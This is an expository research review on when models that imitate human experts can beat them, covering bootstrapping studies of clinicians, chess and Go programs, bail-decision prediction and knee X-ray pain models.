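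Take the doctors who prescribe an inhaler to 60% of coughing patients. Here are three explanations of their notes.

- They want patients to recover and overrate inhalers.
- They want to prescribe exactly what they prescribe, and do so flawlessly.
- They want patients to keep coughing and are bad at bringing it about.

All three explanations fit the notes equally well, and more notes would not separate them, even if they covered every situation a doctor could meet. The choice between them matters a great deal if a model is meant to improve on the doctors, because it should prescribe fewer inhalers under the first explanation and copy the doctors exactly under the second. Whatever the model does, its shortfall would be at least half the worst possible under some goal that fits the evidence.

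Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not resolve this ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states the explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the doctors' behaviour, and "they want to do whatever they do" adds almost nothing to that minimum. A realistic account is longer because it must describe both a goal and a set of human errors. The perverse account is about as simple as the realistic one, since it only reverses the goal and the way the doctors pursue it. This part of the argument is less formal than the theorem, because program length depends on the programming language and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

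We must already share some assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong, because we constantly judge that others have made mistakes and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but claim that these assumptions can't come from behaviour alone. A few modest assumptions could still be enough to infer what people want from what they do. They cite work in which Evans and colleagues infer people's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future.

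Pan and colleagues' experiment illustrates this reply. They assume that every demonstrator mixes the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour, in different proportions. Their program learns to predict which demonstrator took each action and uses this to estimate everyone's skill. It can separate the two kinds of behaviour but may mistake the bad kind for the good, and so treat the worst demonstrators as the best. The researchers therefore ask an expert to check five actions, though checking one worked about as well. After further practice in the simulator, the resulting models earned at least twice the reward of every rival method that also lacked skill labels, and beat the average in the data for three of the four robots.

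The reply is convincing in principle, but the experiment was a favourable test because the researchers built the demonstrators to fit the assumption about good and bad behaviour. Real doctors may all make the same mistake, in which case comparing them would not reveal it. Noisy rationality has the same weakness. If most doctors overrate inhalers, anyone who models their errors as random will conclude that inhalers serve the doctors' goal.

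Besides knowing the goal, a model needs to know which actions achieve it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what every action leads to, and Pan and colleagues' models could learn this by practising in a simulator. In medicine, the goal is often fairly clear, but which treatment achieves it is not. A model can't learn that from doctors' choices if the doctors don't know it either. In hiring, the goal is uncertain, so inferring it could be more useful. But an employer who keeps choosing confident speakers may value confidence or may be mistaking it for ability, and the hiring records look the same either way.

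## When does a model outperform the people it copied?

Suppose every doctor in two groups picks the right treatment for a cough 70% of the time. In the first group, each doctor has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong treatment for any given patient, for reasons unrelated to the patient, such as tiredness or a rushed appointment. In the second group, all the doctors choose the wrong treatment for the same 30% of patients, perhaps because the same textbook taught them to overrate inhalers.

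In the first group, a model that always gives the most common answer will be right for practically every patient, given enough records, because right answers outnumber wrong ones for each patient. In the second group, it will be right for 70% of patients, and records from more doctors won't help. The first group's mistakes are *noise*, meaning variation in people's decisions that is unrelated to the merits of the case and tends to cancel out in an average. The second group's mistakes are *shared error*, which averaging doesn't remove because most people err in the same direction.

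Noise cancels fairly quickly. If there are two treatments to choose from, a majority vote among three doctors from the first group is right 78% of the time. With 11 doctors it is right 92% of the time, and with 25 it is right 98% of the time. A model can pool the decisions that doctors made about similar patients, so each patient doesn't have to see 25 doctors.

Most real groups presumably lie somewhere in between. If all the doctors fail with the same 20% of patients and make scattered mistakes with the rest, so that each is right 70% of the time overall, the most common answer is right 80% of the time. Choosing the most common answer can also backfire, as in the earlier example where most doctors prescribed an inhaler that usually failed.

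All of this is consistent with the proof that a faithful imitator can't beat the best person it copies, because a model that always picks the most common answer isn't a faithful imitator. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) lists five ways an imitator can outperform the people it copies, starting with noise.

### Replacing an expert with a model of the expert

Psychologists studied this effect long before language models existed. They collected one expert's judgements of many cases, fitted a formula that predicted those judgements from the recorded facts, and used the formula in the expert's place. Such a formula is a *model of the judge*. Psychologists call the method judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling technique called the bootstrap. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces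 the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later the American vice-president, who wanted to model how experts judged corn. Economists have since built a similar model of judges who set bail.

Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) is a classic test of whether a model can outperform the people it copied. The psychologist Paul Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to look at 861 psychiatric patients' scores on a personality questionnaire and rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The patients already had diagnoses, so Goldberg could check the ratings. For each clinician, he fitted a linear formula that predicted the clinician's ratings from a weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores. He did not use the diagnoses to fit the formulas.

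The table gives the correlation between each set of ratings and the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Average clinician | 0.28 |
| Average model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| All 29 clinicians' ratings, averaged | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Best linear formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

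In 25 of the 29 cases, the model was more accurate than the clinician it copied. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the model was still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. He attributed this to the fact that clinicians get bored, tired or distracted and may rate the same patient differently on another day, whereas a formula always gives the same answer.

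The gain was small, though. The average clinician was 0.18 below the best formula, and modelling the clinicians closed only 0.03 of that gap. Averaging all 29 clinicians closed 0.07, presumably because it cancels differences in how they weigh the scores as well as each one's inconsistency. Modelling the averaged ratings brought no further gain. Neither method would remove mistakes common to all 29, and Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that a model will repeat the judges' "common misconceptions".

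These results contradict Acemoglu's claim that a copy performs about as well as the average person, at least as a general rule. But they support his view that it is hard to identify the best people without knowing outcomes. Goldberg looked for signs that might identify the best clinician to model, and found that a clinician's consistency had no relation to accuracy. Clinicians who agreed closely with the group produced models about as good as the group's average rating, while those who disagreed with it produced much better or much worse models.

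### How much of the gain comes from the expert's knowledge?

A model of an expert's judgement might do well because it captures what the expert knows, or merely because it is consistent. To separate these explanations, Dawes and Corrigan built 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of several tasks. They fixed only whether each fact counted for or against, so that good grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. The table gives the average correlations for the four tasks that involved predictions about real people.

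| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Formula fitted to outcomes, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

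Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, and equal weights beat the judges' weights every time. The experts contributed mostly by knowing which facts mattered and in which direction. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and recording information but bad at combining it.

In a study by Einhorn, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated how severe each case was. The severity ratings were practically unrelated to how long the patients survived. But the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival when Einhorn fitted a formula to the survival times. A model that copied the severity ratings would have predicted survival about as badly as the ratings did, even though the doctors had noticed the relevant features.

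These results may not apply to modern AI. A linear formula with 11 weights is too simple to reproduce most of an expert's inconsistency, so it removes noise almost automatically. A large neural network can learn much more complicated habits, good and bad, and it removes noise only if something steers it towards the typical decision.

### How large the gain usually is

*General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) argues that a model fitted to a person's judgements will judge slightly better than that person under almost any realistic conditions. If so, people can safely use such a model when they have no outcomes to check it against, which is when they need it most.

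Later research also mostly finds that models outperform the people they copied, but only slightly. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 models. They left out studies in which people received feedback on their accuracy, because workers rarely get it. The models did better than the people in 42 of the 52 tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10, so the experts' gain could easily be zero. In the 13 medical tasks with expert judges, the average gain was 0.01. In one of these, 40 general practitioners decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and their models' decisions matched a guideline expert's slightly less closely than their own did.

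Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected for problems such as measurement error, which raised the average gain to 0.23. They prefer this figure, but it comes from a smaller set of tasks in which experts gained more than novices, the reverse of the first result. The uncorrected figure is probably closer to what someone using these models would have seen.

Whether a model beats the expert it copied can also depend on technical choices, such as how the data are scaled. Dawes describes a study by Libby in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their models about 72%, the only published case Dawes knew of in which the models failed to beat the experts. Goldberg then rescaled some skewed financial ratios and refitted the models, and 72% of the models beat the officer they copied. Ranking the firms by the ratio of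 assets to liabilities alone got 80% right.

Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, tested the method in the situation it was meant for, where the people judging have no outcomes to learn from. They asked 1,440 Americans to estimate the average high temperature in each month for three cities, one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern, and gave them no feedback. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for a city and compared both the estimates and the curve with the real temperatures.

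People estimating temperatures unaided were wrong by 16.1°F on average, and fitting smooth curves to their estimates reduced this by 0.75°F. Other participants could first look at a curve of real temperatures for an American city of their choice. Their average error was 12.7°F, and modelling their estimates reduced it by another 0.63°F. The gains from modelling were largest for southern cities, with no clear gain for American ones. Modelling therefore removed about 5% of the error, while access to real data from another city removed about 20%. This makes sense because a smooth curve removes erratic jumps between months but doesn't correct a mistaken belief, such as that July is hot in Sydney.

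### The lens model equation

Psychologists have an equation that separates noise, shared error and private information. Suppose a doctor predicts how many weeks each patient's cough will last. We can fit one linear formula that predicts her predictions from the facts in the notes, and another that predicts how long the coughs really lasted from the same facts. The *lens model equation*, in the form that Goldberg used, is

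*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Every letter stands for a correlation.

- *r*ₐ is the doctor's accuracy, the correlation between her predictions and the results.
- *R*ₑ is how well the best linear formula can predict the results from the notes. It is low if coughs are unpredictable or the notes leave out something important.
- *R*ₛ is how well a linear formula can reproduce the doctor's own predictions. It measures her consistency.
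- *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if she gives every fact its proper relative weight, and lower if she overrates some facts and underrates others.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas miss. It is positive if the doctor departs from her usual formula in the right direction, for example because a patient told her something that isn't in the notes.

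The equation has two terms because the doctor's predictions and the results each split into a part that a formula can reproduce from the notes and a leftover part. Because of how we fit the formulas, the leftovers are uncorrelated with the facts in the notes, so the doctor can be accurate in only two ways. Her formula can match the best formula, which gives the first term, or her leftovers can match the leftovers in the results, which gives the second. The square roots measure how large the leftovers are.

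A model of the doctor applies her formula with perfect consistency, so the formula explains all of the model's judgements. *R*ₛ therefore becomes 1, the second term disappears, and the model's accuracy is *G* · *R*ₑ. A formula fitted to the results is just as consistent and also has the right weights, so *G* becomes 1 as well and its accuracy is *R*ₑ.

If *G* = 0.7, *R*ₑ = 0.6 and *R*ₛ = 0.75, and the doctor has no private information (*C* = 0), her accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.75, or about 0.32. The model of the doctor reaches 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the formula fitted to results reaches 0.60. If *C* is 0.3 instead, the second term becomes 0.3 × 0.80 × 0.66, or about 0.16, which raises the doctor's accuracy to 0.47.

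| | *C* = 0 | *C* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Model of the doctor | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Formula fitted to results | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The model now does worse than the doctor because it leaves out her private information as well as her noise. With these numbers, the two perform equally well when *C* is about 0.2. The formula fitted to results still outperforms her, but she would do better than the formula if *C* were above about 0.54.

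Copying one doctor removes the noise that lowers *R*ₛ but keeps the wrong weights that lower *G*. Pooling many doctors raises *G* if they get the weights wrong in different ways, but not if they all overrate the same symptom. However, a doctor might also use a rule that a linear formula can't express, such as worrying about weight loss only when the patient also has night sweats. That rule would lower *R*ₛ, as noise does, and if it's a good rule, it would raise *C*, as private information does.

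For Goldberg's clinicians, the average values were *G* = 0.68, *R*ₑ = 0.46, *R*ₛ = 0.77 and *C* = 0.08. Their accuracy was limited most by how weakly the questionnaire scores predicted the diagnosis, which no way of combining the scores could fix. The next biggest limit was the weights they gave the scores, which were preserved in the models of their judgements.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, averaged these quantities over 259 task settings from 78 papers. People's accuracy averaged 0.55 and their models' accuracy 0.64. *C* averaged only 0.05 overall, but it was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. *C* was also higher in tasks where people had to find or assess the facts themselves (0.13) than in tasks where the experimenters supplied them (0.03). The models' advantage was smaller when people had to find or assess the facts themselves and when the judges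 were more experienced.

Most of the settings were laboratory experiments, and in most settings people received the facts ready-made. Someone given only the model's inputs has little chance to use private information. A doctor who talks to the patient and listens to her chest has a much better chance, so the models would probably do less well against doctors in a clinic than they did in these studies.

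### Chess programs that copied weak players

Modern AI copies many people at once, so it has far more noise to cancel. Zhang and colleagues, who gave the proof about faithful imitators, also ran a chess experiment to see what happens when the imitator stops being faithful. They used about a billion human games played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. The models, called ChessFormers, were small language models trained to continue the written record of a game, without being given the rules or shown the board.

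The *temperature* setting controls how such a model picks its next move. At a temperature of 1, it draws moves in the proportions it has learned, and close to 0, it nearly always plays the move it gives the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three levels of difficulty. With the temperature close to 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, which put the first roughly 500 points above the best players it had learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed the highest rating in its data.

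The improvement came mostly from a few important positions. By Stockfish's evaluation, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning for the model trained on the weakest players by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one terrible move, and different players blunder in different places. In any given position most of them avoid the blunder, so a model that plays the most likely move avoids it too.

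To explain why the third model failed to improve on its data, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in this way. Players at 1500 may all miss the same deep idea, so a vote among them won't find it. The researchers support this by showing that players' moves varied less in the data sets with higher rating limits. They could measure this only in positions that came up over 100 times, mostly near the start or end of a game, so the explanation is plausible but not proved.

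The game records also included the final result, so the ChessFormers did not learn purely from behaviour. The result comes after the moves, so a model could not look it up when choosing a move. But learning to predict who would win may have helped it tell good positions from bad ones. Retraining the models on records without results would be a cleaner test.

The Maia models, an earlier family of chess programs, also learned by imitating people, but each Maia copies players from one narrow rating band. Zhang and colleagues used three of them, trained on players rated 1100–1200, 1500–1600 and 1900–2000, as opponents to place Stockfish on the Lichess rating scale. They don't report how strong the three Maias were. Comparing each Maia's strength with that of the players it copied would help test their explanation, because if it is right, the Maia trained on the weakest players should exceed its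 sources by the most.

Chess is also a favourable case because the players all want to win, they see the whole board, and their game records omit nothing comparable to a patient's remark. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

### Three routes past the experts

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform the experts it learned from: *denoising* (removing noise), *selection* and *generalisation*. To test them, the researchers built a large web of invented facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained language models on paragraphs those experts wrote. Because the researchers had made up the facts, they could score every answer.

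**Denoising** works when the experts answer the same questions and make unrelated mistakes. In one test, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on all of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers according to the probabilities it had learned, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

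A crowd can be this accurate even when four in five of its members are wrong, because the right answer needs only more votes than any single wrong answer. Here the wrong answers were spread over many possibilities. But a doctor choosing between an inhaler and a new blood-pressure drug has few ways to be wrong. If only 20% of doctors chose correctly, the most common choice would be wrong.

**Selection** works when different people are good at different things and each mostly handles what they are good at. Suppose Doctor A treats asthma correctly 90% of the time and drug side effects 50% of the time, and Doctor B is the other way round. On an even mix of patients, each doctor is right 70% of the time. If each doctor handles nine in ten of the cases that suit them, a model that copies their notes exactly will be right 86% of the time on the same mix (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%). The model beats both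 doctors without dropping any rare choices because the cases don't go to them at random.

Abreu and colleagues prove that a model copying two experts can outperform both only if, on average, the expert who is better at a type of case also supplies more of the examples of it. In their experiment, each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts, but with enough experts the model answered almost everything correctly. It did better the more strictly the experts kept to subjects they knew.

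Selection also weakens Acemoglu's point that developers can't tell whom to copy. Developers don't have to identify the best people if those who know most about a subject also write most about it. That assumption seems fair for cryptography or contract law. It is less safe for a lingering cough, because family doctors probably write far more notes about coughs than lung specialists do, and worried patients may write more than either.

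**Generalisation** means combining facts when no single expert knows all of them. One specialist may know that a new pill belongs to a certain family of drugs, and another that this family can cause a cough. A model that learned both facts could identify the pill as a possible cause of a cough, even if neither specialist ever had. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that needed two facts from different experts. Their model had learned nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, against 20% for simple guessing strategies. Its score rose above 60% when it wrote down the intermediate fact before answering.

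This route needs more from the data than the other two. The experts' facts have to fit together, and the model needs many examples of people combining facts. The model reached the 34% after training on all 80,000 available two-step examples, and its score had risen steadily as the researchers added more. Rewording the single facts in different ways raised it only to 37%.

All these experiments used facts that are either true or false, whereas a treatment decision involves weighing several considerations, so the percentages may not carry over to medicine. The requirements for each route should still apply, because they follow from how the route works. Selection requires somebody in the data who is already good at the type of case in question, and generalisation requires people to have written down the pieces that the model combines. Abreu and colleagues point out that their scheme does not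 cover discovering a new skill.

An organisation can measure how consistent its experts are without any data on outcomes. A hospital could give the same notes to 20 doctors and count how often they disagree, or give one doctor the same notes twice and check whether the answer changes. If the answers vary a lot, a model copying all the doctors has errors to remove. But if the doctors agree, they may all be right or all be making the same mistake, and the hospital can't tell which until it finds out what happened to the patients.

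## How much does outcome data add when the same task is learned both ways?

When a record contains both decisions and results, researchers can train one model to copy the decisions and another to predict the results, then compare them on the same cases. Judgement-heavy work rarely produces such records. Bail hearings in New York City come close, because a judge decides whether to release each defendant and the court later finds out whether the decision went wrong, at least for those released.

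### Two models of the same bail hearings

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law requires judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They use "crime" as shorthand for failing to appear, so their main New York crime figures measure missed court dates, not robberies or assaults.

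They trained two models on facts available to the judge, such as the defendant's age, current charge, and earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates. The *outcome model* learned from released defendants to predict who would miss court. The *predicted judge* learned to predict whether a judge would release the defendant, and used no information about what defendants did afterwards. It is like the models of the judge that psychologists built, but it pools the decisions of many judges.

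Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues designed the comparison to avoid that question. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges, since the court knew whether each of them came back. They then used each model to choose whom to detain from this group, starting with the defendants most likely to miss court for the outcome model, and those a judge was most likely to detain for the predicted judge. They compared the results with those of the stricter judges, who detain more people and so have fewer missed court dates.

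The table gives the extra detention needed for the same reduction in missed court dates, in percentage points of all defendants.

| Judges compared with the most lenient fifth | Reduction in missed court dates | Extra detention by the judges | By the predicted judge | By the outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 9.9% | 6.6 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Third | 13.7% | 9.6 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
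| Fourth | 20.6% | 13.5 | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| Strictest fifth | 30.7% | 22.3 | 16.6 | 11.2 |

In the first row, the judges detained an extra 6.6% of defendants, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Detaining an extra 4.7% selected using the predicted judge, or 2.8% selected using the outcome model, could have achieved the same reduction.

Kleinberg and colleagues write that the predicted judge achieves roughly half of the outcome model's gain. By the measure in the table, the share is between 43% and 52%. It is smaller if we hold detention fixed. By detaining an extra 6.6% of defendants, the judges reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. With the same number of detentions, the predicted judge would have reduced them by 13.4% and the outcome model by 20.1%, so the predicted judge closes only about a third of the gap between the judges and the outcome model. Goldberg's models of clinicians closed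 about a sixth of the equivalent gap.

A model trained only on judges' decisions therefore did better than the judges, whereas Acemoglu would expect it to do about as well as the average judge. But learning from outcomes added a further improvement that was about as large, or larger, depending on the measure.

### Why the copy beat the judges

The predicted judge did better than the real judges, even though it uses only recorded facts and they also see the defendant in the courtroom. Many economists would expect the opposite, because they would assume that the extra information helps. Whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern must therefore have hurt their decisions on average. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a judge's mood or a striking detail, such as the defendant's appearance, may have played a part. In a later paper, Mullainathan, one of the researchers, writes that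 the same judge treats cases differently from day to day.

Pooling could also explain the result, because a model fitted to many judges averages out the differences between them as well as each judge's inconsistency. To check this, the researchers built separate models of individual judges who had heard at least 5,000 cases. Each of these models also outperformed the judges' actual decisions, so pooling can't be the whole explanation.

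Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the unrecorded factors "create noise, not signal". Their result supports the slightly weaker claim that these factors did more harm than good. A judge might learn something useful from the defendant's behaviour in one case and be misled by it in three others. A model that imitates the judge from the recorded facts alone would lose the useful observation along with the misleading ones, and still make better decisions overall.

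The rest of the outcome model's advantage probably comes largely from errors that judges share. Among the defendants most likely to miss court, the predicted judge rated some likely to be detained and others unlikely. Its estimates depend only on the recorded facts, so a judge's bad mood can't explain the difference. Judges seem to have habitually treated certain kinds of risky defendant as safe, and a model that copies them will do the same. The outcome model estimated that 62.6% of the riskiest 1% of defendants would miss court if released, yet judges released almost half of them. Of those released, 56.3% did miss court.

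This also explains why greater strictness helped less than it could have. The second most lenient group of judges detained more defendants than the most lenient group. All of the additional detainees could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did.

### Were the judges pursuing a different goal?

A judge might knowingly release someone who is likely to miss court, perhaps because the person poses no danger or has a family to support. The outcome model would then be better at a task the judge was not trying to do.

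Kleinberg and colleagues simulated replacing all the judges' decisions with a ranking by the outcome model. The simulation released some people whom judges had detained, so the researchers had to assume that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. In the published version (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), the simulated gain was up to 24.7% fewer missed court dates with the same detention rate, or up to 41.9% less detention with no more missed dates.

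The working paper also reports results under the very pessimistic assumption that everyone released beyond the most lenient judges' limits would miss court. The gains then fell to 14% and 19%. Ranking defendants by the predicted judge again gave results between those of the real judges and the outcome model.

The outcome model also did better than the judges on arrests for new crimes, including violent ones, although its developers had trained it only on missed court dates. But the size of each gain depended heavily on which outcome they chose for training. The next table compares two versions of the model with the judges at the same release rate.

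| Outcome used for training | Change in missed court dates | Change in arrests for murder, rape or robbery |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court dates | −24.7% | −13.3% |
| Arrests for murder, rape or robbery | −3.4% | −57.3% |

Someone therefore has to decide which outcome matters before a model can learn to improve it. New York law specifies that outcome for bail decisions, though practice may differ.

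Judges may also care about racial equality. The researchers found that they could reduce missed court dates by 22.7% while keeping the shares of Black and Hispanic people in jail no higher than under the judges, and no higher than these groups' shares of all defendants. They had no data on jobs or families, so they cite indirect evidence from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which judges who received statistical guidelines changed their decisions to fit them. They infer that those judges had not already been doing what they thought best. The inference is fairly weak, because a judge might also follow official guidelines to avoid blame.

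Among the riskiest 1% of defendants whom judges released without asking for any money, 59% missed court. Judges may have meant to keep other risky defendants in jail but set bail that those defendants could afford. That can't explain the mistakes about people who were released without having to pay.

The basic result also held outside New York. Kleinberg and colleagues used data on 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large American counties to train an outcome model that predicted either a missed court date or a new arrest. Using the model to decide whom to release, at the judges' own release rate, would have reduced these events by about 19%. The national data did not identify the judges, so the researchers could not compare lenient judges with strict ones, and the 19% figure depends on the assumption about how detained people would have behaved if released.

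All these figures come from simulations in which judges always follow the model. They measure how much information the records contain, so they are suited to comparing the two ways of learning, but a real court might gain more or less than they suggest.

### Go: one network design, two kinds of training

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles in the board game Go, by four games to one in March 2016. That victory shows little about imitation alone, because AlphaGo had already learned from outcomes. Its developers first trained a network to predict expert players' moves, then improved it by reinforcement learning. They then used games the program played against itself to train a second network to predict the winner.

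*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program trained without human games. It began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

The match does not isolate the effect of the training data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In separate tests, two changes to the design each added about 600 Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Silver and colleagues made a much fairer comparison by also training a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games.

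| | Network trained on human games | AlphaGo Zero's network after three days |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professionals' games | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The network trained on human games was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was better at predicting who would win and was the stronger player within 24 hours of starting to train. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, predicted 51.3% of the professionals' moves, still fewer than the network trained on human games.

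### How AlphaGo Zero improves on its own moves

AlphaGo Zero's network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, *p*, and an estimate of who will win, *v*. Training adjusts the network to minimise

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

plus a small penalty that discourages overfitting. Here *z* is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and π gives the moves that the network should learn to predict. The first term makes the network better at predicting the winner. The second is the imitation objective from the start of this report, with π in place of the recorded human actions.

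AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation, but it imitates a stronger version of itself. Before each move, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations, exploring possible continuations and using the network to judge the resulting positions. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network learns to predict those moves, which makes the next search stronger. The results of finished games correct the network's estimates of who is winning, so the program doesn't just reinforce its own mistakes.

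Silver and colleagues trained the comparison network with the same formula but set π to the move a human had made. Those moves don't change during training. The network can learn to predict them better, but the second term doesn't reward it for choosing a better move that the player missed.

The comparison still doesn't fully separate imitation from learning from results. The network trained on human games also learned from who had won them, though the researchers gave that signal only a hundredth of its usual weight. The games came from amateurs on an internet server, so copying professionals might have produced a stronger player. Unlike the network trained on human games, AlphaGo Zero could generate new games from its own improving play and learn from their results.

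Starting from human examples doesn't necessarily limit a program that also learns from results. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started by copying human moves, and it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, but Master also relied on some hand-designed features, so the human games may not explain the whole gap. Demis Hassabis and David Silver of DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge" in a blog post quoted by Scientific American. AlphaGo Master's record suggests that training on outcomes had already removed most of that constraint.

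### Knee X-rays and heart attacks

Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays on a scale from 0 to 4. In one test, the predictions of a neural network trained to reproduce these grades accounted for 87% of the variation in them. But the grades accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how much pain patients reported, so even a network that reproduced them perfectly would predict pain poorly.

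The same researchers trained another network of the same design to predict each patient's pain from the X-ray. They used 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 American patients who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, and tested the network on 1,295 other patients. Its predictions accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, about 60% more than the radiologists' grades did. Even so, 16% is a small share, because many things besides the knee's appearance affect how much it hurts.

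The gain was larger in explaining a racial gap in pain that had puzzled doctors. Black patients in the study reported more pain than other patients, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced that gap by only 9%, which made it seem that most of the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress. Adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it by 43%. The X-rays therefore contained signs of painful damage that the grading system, developed decades earlier in white British populations, had missed.

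Copying radiologists more accurately would not have uncovered those signs, because the grades left them out. Einhorn found something similar with Hodgkin's disease, where doctors recorded useful features but combined them badly. Here, the pain scores helped the network find features that the radiologists' standard measurements didn't fully capture. Adding those measurements to the analysis did not weaken the relationship between the network's predictions and pain.

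The benefit also depended on which patients were in the training data. The researchers retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with networks trained on the same number of X-rays from a racially mixed group. The networks trained on the mixed group reduced the racial gap in unexplained pain by about twice as much.

Pain scores are only partly outcome data in the sense used here, because they record what the patient felt around the time of the X-ray, not whether a treatment worked. If surgeons used the network's score instead of the radiologists' grade to decide who was eligible for a knee replacement, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11% to 22%. The study can't show whether those extra operations would relieve the pain. Researchers would have to follow patients after surgery to find out.

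The pain network also learned from experts' judgements. During training, it learned to predict the radiologists' grades and 18 other features of the X-ray along with the pain score, because the researchers wanted to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns. As with AlphaGo Master, combining expert judgements with a closer measure of what mattered worked well.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2023) come closer to a real treatment decision by studying which patients doctors should test for a heart attack. They trained a model to estimate each patient's risk and looked for cases where doctors' decisions didn't match the estimate. They then used the patients' later health to work out whether the doctor had made a mistake or had information that the model lacked.

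Doctors tested many patients whom the model could identify as low-risk and who did not benefit from the test. They also failed to test some patients at predictably high risk. Telling doctors to test more or less would not correct both errors, because they would need to change which patients they test.

This is evidence of how much doctors could improve, more than a direct comparison of two ways of learning. A model that copied the doctors might remove some of their inconsistency, as the predicted judge did, but it would still test low-risk patients wherever doctors habitually do. Mullainathan worked on both this study and the bail study, and they use a similar approach, so they are not entirely independent evidence.

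### Agreement with experts can be misleading

Learning from outcomes made models less like the experts in both Go and radiology. AlphaGo Zero predicted professionals' moves less often than the network trained on human games. The pain network's scores, converted to the radiologists' five-point scale, matched the radiologists' scores on only 49% of the X-rays. A hospital that judged the network by its agreement with radiologists would have rejected it in favour of the one trained to imitate them.

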